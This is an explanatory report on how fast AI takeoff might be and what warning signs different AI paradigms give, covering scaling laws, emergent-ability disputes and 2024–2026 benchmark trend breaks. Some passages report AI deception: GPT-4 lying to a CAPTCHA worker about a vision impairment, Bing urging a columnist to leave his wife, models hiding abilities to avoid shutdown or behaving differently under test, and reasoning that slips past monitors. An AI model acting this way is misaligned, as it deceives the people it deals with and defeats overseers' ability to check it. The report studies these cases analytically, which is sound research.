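# How AI takeoff speed and warning signs depend on the kind of AI that leads

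## Takeoff, paradigms and warning signs: the terms of the comparison

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People have disagreed since at least 2008 about how long that period will last and how much warning there will be. Much of the debate took place before anyone knew which kind of AI would lead. The leaders turned out to be large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. They have improved since 2020 as developers gave them more text and more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system). Outsiders could follow much of this progress because training error fell along curves that researchers had fitted in advance, the training runs needed buildings full of chips, and millions of people used the early, weak versions.

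None of that is inherent to AI. A program that taught itself by playing games, or a simulated brain, might have reached the same abilities along a different curve and with more warning or less. Each of these is a paradigm, a basic way of building AI with its own main input, such as text and compute, hand-written rules or brain scans. The question for all the cases that follow is how far the speed of a takeoff and its warning signs depend on the paradigm.

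### Speed and continuity

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Takeoff begins when a machine reaches general human-level intelligence and ends when one is radically superintelligent, though neither point is sharply defined. AI Impacts, a research group, instead describes takeoff by influence, as AI going from a small force in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for when this has happened are generally ambiguous. AI's abilities can grow before its influence does. For example, a system might be better than every living engineer for a year before regulators let it build anything. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective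 say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed". The comparison of paradigms concerns capabilities takeoff speed, measured in calendar time.

Continuity is a different property from speed. Progress is continuous when each system is only somewhat better than the last, whatever the interval between them. Suppose a laboratory releases a new version every week, each 10 percent better than the one before, on a scale where a human professional scores 100. Starting from 100, the score reaches 259 after ten weeks and about 1,190 after half a year, and it passes 10,000 in the forty-ninth week, although no single release is a large jump. Now suppose instead that a discovery takes the score from 20 to 100 overnight, and that it then rises by 3 percent a year. That progress is discontinuous, but the climb from 100 to 10,000 would take about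 156 years.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows more closely how people would experience such a curve. In its example, an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but observers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper about a benchmark in a third-tier journal, while in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. The growth rate is the same throughout, so continuous growth by itself guarantees very little warning.

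The older literature often uses "slow takeoff" to mean "continuous takeoff", which has confused many readers. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively suggests that a continuous takeoff should on average take less calendar time than a discontinuous one. When progress is continuous, AI helps to build better AI from early on, whereas when it comes in a jump, hardly anyone applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end.

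### Effort and recalcitrance

Bostrom tied the speed of improvement to two quantities:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, Benthall (2017) points out that Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, so numbers can only illustrate the relation.

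Two projects can gain ability at the same rate with very different amounts of effort. A company that puts in 1,000 units of effort against a recalcitrance of 100 gains 10 points of ability a month, and so does a small group that puts in 10 units against a recalcitrance of 1. Their monthly gains look the same on a chart, but the company has thousands of staff, as well as chip orders, power contracts and investors who ask how their money was spent. The small group pays a few salaries and runs a modest cluster of computers.

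The difference between effort and recalcitrance matters most when the speed changes. Suppose a project applies 10 units of effort against a recalcitrance of 100, and so advances a tenth of a point a month. It can reach 10 points a month by raising its effort a hundredfold, which takes years of fundraising and construction that outsiders can see. A new idea could produce the same speedup by cutting recalcitrance from 100 to 1, with no change in the project's spending from one day to the next.

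Bostrom expected recalcitrance to vary with the route to machine intelligence. It could be very low for AI algorithms if only one last insight was missing. It could also be low for content, because a machine might read what humanity has already written, and for hardware, because a project can buy more. He found recalcitrance for brain emulation hard to judge beforehand, but thought it would probably fall after the first human-level emulation, once engineers could work on software instead of scanning tissue. A commenter on the reading-group summary raised a good objection to the content and hardware cases: a project would probably have read the internet and bought the cheap hardware before reaching human level. These easy gains are large only if they are still available at that point, which depends on the paradigm.

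Effort can also change, because an AI may come to supply part of it. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the system's own work becomes the main driver of its improvement. Benthall models the simplest case, in which effort is a fixed outside contribution plus a share that grows with the system's ability. Suppose outsiders supply 10 units, the system supplies as many units as its ability score, and recalcitrance stays at 10. Crossover then comes at an ability of 10, where the system gains 2 points a month. It gains 11 a month at an ability of 100 and 101 at 1,000, so its growth is exponential. But recalcitrance may also rise as the easy discoveries run out. If it equals 9 plus a tenth of the ability score, the system still gains 2 points a month at an ability of 10, but only 5.8 at 100 and 9.3 at 1,000. The gain never exceeds 10, so growth approaches a straight line.

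Benthall says that Bostrom overlooked this possibility. That seems a little unfair, since Bostrom expects in the chapter that emulations will eventually see diminishing returns. A bigger problem is that the two curves are nearly the same at the start. At an ability of 20, the monthly gains are 3 points and 2.7 points, and no real measure of AI ability is precise enough to distinguish them.

### Two disputes about speed

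Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts; "foom" means very rapid self-improvement. The two agreed on a fair amount, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent, according to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume.

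In the 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky based his case on self-improvement, arguing that an AI rewriting its own methods should either stall quickly or improve extremely fast, since steady improvement at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Hanson took this to imply about sixty doublings of capability in a week, or one every three hours, and found no precedent for it in the history of economic growth. In his view, tools get better through thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community, so no one team should be able to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the argument did not depend on the rise taking a week and would work just as well if it took two years. Hanson said that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might then have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a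 secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which kind of AI would come first. Hanson expected emulated brains, while Yudkowsky expected a program built on a few deep insights. Neither was picturing a language model. Some of their apparent disagreement about speed was therefore about paradigm.

By 2021 Yudkowsky's main opponent was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano (2018) had argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff would be gradual, because a slightly worse version of any powerful AI should come first and already change the world. As a test of this view, he predicted a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (World output now doubles in roughly 25 years.) According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Christiano still allowed about a one-in-three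 chance of a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky answered that people find the smooth curve afterwards, when they know what to plot. He added that regulation could keep useful but weaker AI out of the economy, and that an AI with reason to avoid being switched off could hide its abilities. His most basic point was that ability may have thresholds, as between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains differ far less than their effects on the world. Christiano replied to this last point that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will select hard for usefulness and so should leave no such gap. His reply is reasonable for systems that companies sell at every stage, but weaker for a paradigm whose early versions nobody can use.

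Passing Christiano's test does not require anything that most people would call slow. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human work and that its output triples every year. With human output held at 100, the sums come out like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
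| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this world counts as a slow takeoff. Output then doubles again in the fifth year. The test is almost worthless as a warning here, because the four-year doubling is complete only when AI already produces as much as all of humanity. A year earlier, the economy had grown by about a third since the start.

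Continuity also doesn't determine whether one project ends up far ahead of the others. The wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists Yudkowsky's scenario as having both a discontinuity and a single dominant project, Christiano's as having neither, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's as having a dominant project but no discontinuity.

### Warning signs, and what to ask of each paradigm

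A warning sign is evidence, visible to developers or outsiders, that AI is approaching a dangerous level of ability. It matters which group can see it. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Their examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They consider the speed-up of AI research by AI the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains, and think the leading laboratories are best placed to track it. Outsiders would therefore see this sign only if the laboratories disclosed it.

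The paradigms to compare are these:

- Large language models learn to predict text and improve as developers add data, size and compute.
- Self-play agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, without human examples.
- Symbolic systems reason with rules and facts that people have written by hand.
- Whole brain emulation would run a particular brain's function in software, from a detailed scan of its structure.
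- A brain-like learning algorithm, so far hypothetical, would learn about as efficiently as a person does, and a small group might find it and run it at once on computers that already exist.

Language models that do AI research are a later stage of the first paradigm, but this report treats them as a separate case because using AI to improve AI could change how quickly capabilities grow.

Only language models have led the way to broadly capable AI. Game-playing programs became superhuman at particular games, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The comparison therefore rests on argument and partial cases, and it is easy to choose cases that suit one's view. In 2021 Christiano pointed to chess engines, which had improved gradually, and Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, the Go program that broke the earlier trend. The Astral Codex Ten essay uses an old name for this exchange of analogies, "reference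 class tennis". Asking the same five questions about every case partly helps, because it makes details that don't fit one's view harder to leave out.

1. What input limits progress? Outsiders can count chips and scanning machines, but they cannot count ideas. Benthall argues that self-modification alone can do little for an agent's powers of prediction, and that it would need better data and faster hardware from outside. If so, even a self-improving system has to acquire things that somebody might notice.

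2. Does any measure predict the progress? A curve that researchers fit beforehand can give warning, while one that they fit afterwards only explains. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect a discontinuity as well as extend a trend.

3. Are weak versions useful? If they are, people buy them, complain about them and write laws about them. If they are not, the paradigm can mature with only specialists watching.

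4. How much compute does it need? A system that needs a large share of the world's chips is hard to hide and slow to copy. One that runs on an ordinary cluster is neither.

5. How long is the gap between the first impressive results and superhuman ones? This is the time left for a response once people have a reason to pay attention. Hanson's hope of stopping a two-year takeoff halfway depended on it.

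## Language models from 2020 to 2025: predictable loss and unpredicted abilities

Large language models are the baseline for the other cases, because no other paradigm has yet led to broadly capable AI. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, teaching it to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They then post-train it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or work through problems. This paradigm looked orderly because pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, followed smooth curves.

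### Pretraining loss and its scaling laws

Researchers calculate the loss on each token by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token and dropping the minus sign. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the actual next token a probability of about one in seven.

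At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They found that loss falls as a power law in size, data or compute, provided that the other two are not holding the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

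L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). Because the exponents are small, doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%, and using ten times the compute reduces it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Developers who rely on scale alone therefore have to keep multiplying their spending, which is hard to hide.

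Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted one formula to size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can guess every next word. A / N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B / D^β is the penalty for limited training data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the constants and got:

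L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty is 0.0752, so its predicted loss is 1.97. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used roughly the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Its size penalty is lower, at 0.0503, but its data penalty is 0.1321, so its predicted loss is 2.00.

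That difference of 0.03 is small, but Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, more than 7 points better than Gopher. The formula does not predict exam scores. It gives a loss of 1.89 for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, but nobody can work out from that number what the larger model would be able to do.

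The scaling laws were also less reliable than they seemed. Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which meant that GPT-3 and its rivals had been trained on far too little text for their size. Loss had fallen smoothly even though developers were dividing compute poorly between size and data, and correcting the balance produced a better model with the same compute. The gain was modest, but it came from an idea, so nobody could have predicted it from the number of chips.

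Besiroglu's team then found mistakes in the correction. They read the positions and colours of 240 dots from a published chart and showed that Hoffmann's constants fitted those points badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely. The paper's confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The main advice did not change, because the refitted formula still gives about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also shows that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated in compute. Loss was predictable for developers who kept to one recipe and remeasured often, at least until it began to fall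 faster in 2026.

### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known case of a developer using such a curve in advance is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. It trained small models by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. It measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss matched the prediction.

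OpenAI also tried to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the Python programming problems in a test called HumanEval, which is closer to measuring an ability than loss is. This time the forecasts were based on small models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

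This is an impressive result, but the method needs a nonzero success rate to extrapolate. OpenAI applied it only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The method can't predict when a larger model will first solve a problem that no small model has solved. Trends can also reverse, as they did on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did better.

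Exam results show how a moderate improvement can look abrupt. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, around the 10th percentile of test takers, and GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th. About four-fifths of human test takers score between those two results, so a 40 percent increase in score was enough to move past all of them.

Outsiders learned of OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss only when the company presented the finished model. OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety, so nobody else could have made the forecast beforehand, and only OpenAI could see this warning sign.

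### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 a group mostly from Google collected cases in which scale seemed to bring something new. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extending the small models' results. Typically the score stays at the level of guessing over a long range of sizes and then climbs. These are some of their cases:

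| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

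GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, which showed that those changes weren't necessary.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its errors are independent, the arithmetic looks like this:

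| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

As models improve at addition, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers starts near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On a 20-question test, a model that gets each digit right half the time will more often than not score zero, and a researcher will record that it cannot add.

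Schaeffer's team tested the GPT-3 family on many more arithmetic problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, the sudden jump in performance disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities Wei had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a close answer.

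This result only partly settles whether new abilities will come with warning, because many things that people care about are all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack takes fifty correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds in about one attempt in 200, and at 98 percent it succeeds in more than one in three. The success rate per step gives early warning, but only to somebody who has already thought of the task, written a test for it and decided to score the parts. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six emergent tasks improved before the scores did, but they pointed out that this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

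Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in test scores that persisted under a different scoring rule. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their twelve tests, scores rose smoothly as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Small and large models with the same loss got about the same scores. On the exam questions, the jump was still there when the team measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which allows partial credit. The squared error of the model's probabilities began to improve earlier, though Du's team argue that this need not mean better answers.

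A developer who knows the loss threshold for an ability can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model will need to reach it. But researchers find the threshold by observing a model that has already crossed it. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to another company's model, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

### Forecasting test scores

Later work has asked why scores are harder to predict than loss, and whether better methods help. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined each step in calculating a multiple-choice score. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to 40 percent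 when they compared the right answer with the listed wrong ones, and fell again when they marked each question simply right or wrong. Scores are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, if a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 30 percent but raises that of a wrong answer from 10 to 35 percent, its loss on the question improves even though its answer changes from right to wrong.

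In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered or showed no trend. Scores on a test of common-sense questions followed a smooth curve in one study but went up and down in another, which offered fewer answer choices.

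A team at Apple is more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and fitted scores directly to compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, which the team rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. On twelve benchmarks, the formula predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about 2 points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on a set of mathematical word problems. These predictions are useful to a company planning its next model, but the team fitted the curve only to runs that already scored at least 5 points above chance, so it has the same limitation as OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval.

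Post-training further complicates prediction, because two products built on the same pretrained model can differ greatly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from thousands of models to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They then checked whether later models stayed within the estimate. The ceiling hardly moved on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics it kept rising, as later models scored higher with the same compute. Tracking compute alone would therefore have underestimated progress in mathematics, where it was fastest.

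Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that an ability is about to emerge. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a model will form induction heads, an internal mechanism for continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A structure that formed earlier in training gave a median of 975 training steps' notice. A rule based on loss correlated equally well with the timing but gave only 50 steps' notice. Induction heads are one small mechanism, and nobody has a comparable precursor for an ability like planning a cyberattack.

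### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky expected surprises but did not claim to know which ones. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

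In July 2025 an experimental language model from OpenAI and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. If Christiano's forecast is taken as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as 16 percent, the result favours Yudkowsky's view by two to one. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had reached gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's view by only 92 to 84.

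The result is weaker evidence of sudden jumps. A year earlier, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they needed up to three days for some problems. People who followed the contest therefore had a year's notice. They could not have predicted the date from pretraining loss, because much of the improvement came from post-training.

### Useful while still weak

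The other source of warning, apart from the curves, was that customers had reason to buy the models years before the models could rival experts. GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard problems on the programming site LeetCode, and its competitive programming rating was below the 5th percentile. But it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, and a great deal of paid work is easy and quick to check.

Governments and investors reacted quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked it. In May shares of Chegg, which sells homework help, lost nearly half their value in a day after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. In November governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. They were all reacting to models that still failed at many ordinary tasks, which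 fits well with Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version comes first and already matters.

People could also read the models' misbehaviour in their output. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages declaring its love for a *New York Times* columnist and urging him to leave his wife. Before the release of GPT-4, testers working with OpenAI had the model ask a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model's written reasoning included a plan to hide that it was one and invent an excuse, and its reply claimed a vision impairment. The testers could read this deception in plain English, and the model was too weak to do much with it.

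Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and a model that can recognise a test might not. Testers would then see less misbehaviour as models improved, even if it had not become less common in ordinary use.

### Paradigm or product

Some of these warnings would have existed no matter who built the models. Loss falls so slowly with compute that developers had to build enormous data centres. A model that learns from all kinds of writing becomes slightly competent at many things long before it is very good at any of them, so even weak versions were useful. The models' output is text, which people can read without special tools.

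Companies made a business decision about whether to release those weak versions to the public. Google had trained LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and then PaLM, but when Schaeffer and colleagues tested the claims of emergence, the GPT models were the only ones in the dispute that outsiders could query. If OpenAI had also kept its models in-house, its loss curves would have been just as smooth and its data centres just as large, but Italy's regulator and Chegg's investors would have had nothing to react to until some company released a stronger model. Companies also chose what to publish about their models, and OpenAI withheld GPT-4's numbers even though Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams had published their formulas.

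Readable reasoning depends on both the paradigm, which produces reasoning in words, and how developers train that reasoning. If a company penalises the bad reasoning that its monitors catch, it may also reward bad reasoning that they miss. This warning sign can then fade even while the loss curve follows its expected path.

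## Breaks in the language-model trend in 2024 and 2026

Scaling laws predict what more data and compute will do for a given recipe. Developers have changed the recipe since 2024, and measures of progress have shown two trend breaks, which are changes in slope or level too large for the earlier scatter to explain. The systems before and after each break were all language models, built by the same companies on the same kind of chips, so the breaks are a fairly mild example of what a change of paradigm might do.

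### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This works best on problems that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. If a model solves a hard problem on one try in ten, a checker can identify the successful try, which more training on human text would not do, and after enough rounds the model may succeed most of the time. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to strengthen, so the method needs a pretrained model that is already fairly good.

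Developers can also let a reasoning model think for longer about each question, which usually improves its answers. The Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas have no term for compute spent on reinforcement learning or longer thinking.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the pace of progress changed. Epoch AI is a research group, and its main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, Epoch AI estimates, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These are some of the scores:

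| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Yes | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

Progress with the older method stayed on trend. Scores rose by 11.4 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in just under two years, or about 6 points a year, so extending the old trend line would have correctly predicted GPT-4.5's score. But o1, released two months earlier, scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5. The first jump came in September 2024, when o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the best model of that June, more than a year's progress at the old rate.

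To test for a break, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record on each of four measures and checked how well they predicted the following months. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the trend broke suddenly or sped up over a short period.

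The date is also uncertain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the ECI began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The April date may result from fitting a line that can bend but not jump, since such a line has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores. If that doesn't explain the date, something sped up progress before the first reasoning model came out.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2. In this test, models write machine-learning code in at most five attempts and without outside tools. Companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may be why a single straight line fitted the results best. There is also only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics,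 where answers are easy to check, and the break may have been much smaller in other kinds of work.

The scale itself is another reason for caution. In its mathematics index, Epoch AI models the chance that a system answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If a is 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent, and two more units raise it to 88 percent. The second unit may be harder or easier to gain than the first, so a doubled slope does not necessarily mean that underlying progress doubled.

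### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon therefore doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every 3.7 months from o1 to GPT-5.

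METR originally estimated that models' time horizons double every seven months. In early 2026, it updated this to about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. Horizons that double every seven months grow about 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two. If they double every 3.5 months, midway between the newer estimates, they grow about 11-fold in one year and 116-fold in two.

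*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined whether this result depends on how METR times people. METR averages only the successful human attempts at each task, estimates the time for tasks where nobody succeeded, and treats these figures as exact. Allowing for these problems changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks. If it had, its times for long tasks would be too short, and the trend would be wrong as well.

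Some observers expected the faster pace to be temporary, with doubling times returning to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it many times over without buying many more chips, but only until it took up a large share. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still reported rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, and said these abilities were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

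### Two models with the same loss

Pretraining loss could not show the 2024 break, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning begins. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's table puts the scores slightly closer, at 129 and 147. Even that 18-point gain would have taken three years at the old rate, but OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart.

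In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, says that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. He also says that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on the ECI but almost no change in loss, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

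Even with accurate loss figures from OpenAI, an outsider in April 2025 would have had no reason to think that o3 was much better than GPT-4o, because those figures covered a part of training that was no longer producing most of the improvement.

### The loss figures of November 2026

In 2026 the reverse happened, and loss fell quickly while the broad capability indices kept to their trends. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), as a step towards safety limits that developers could share. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each value into the probability that the model typically gives to the actual next token.

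| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

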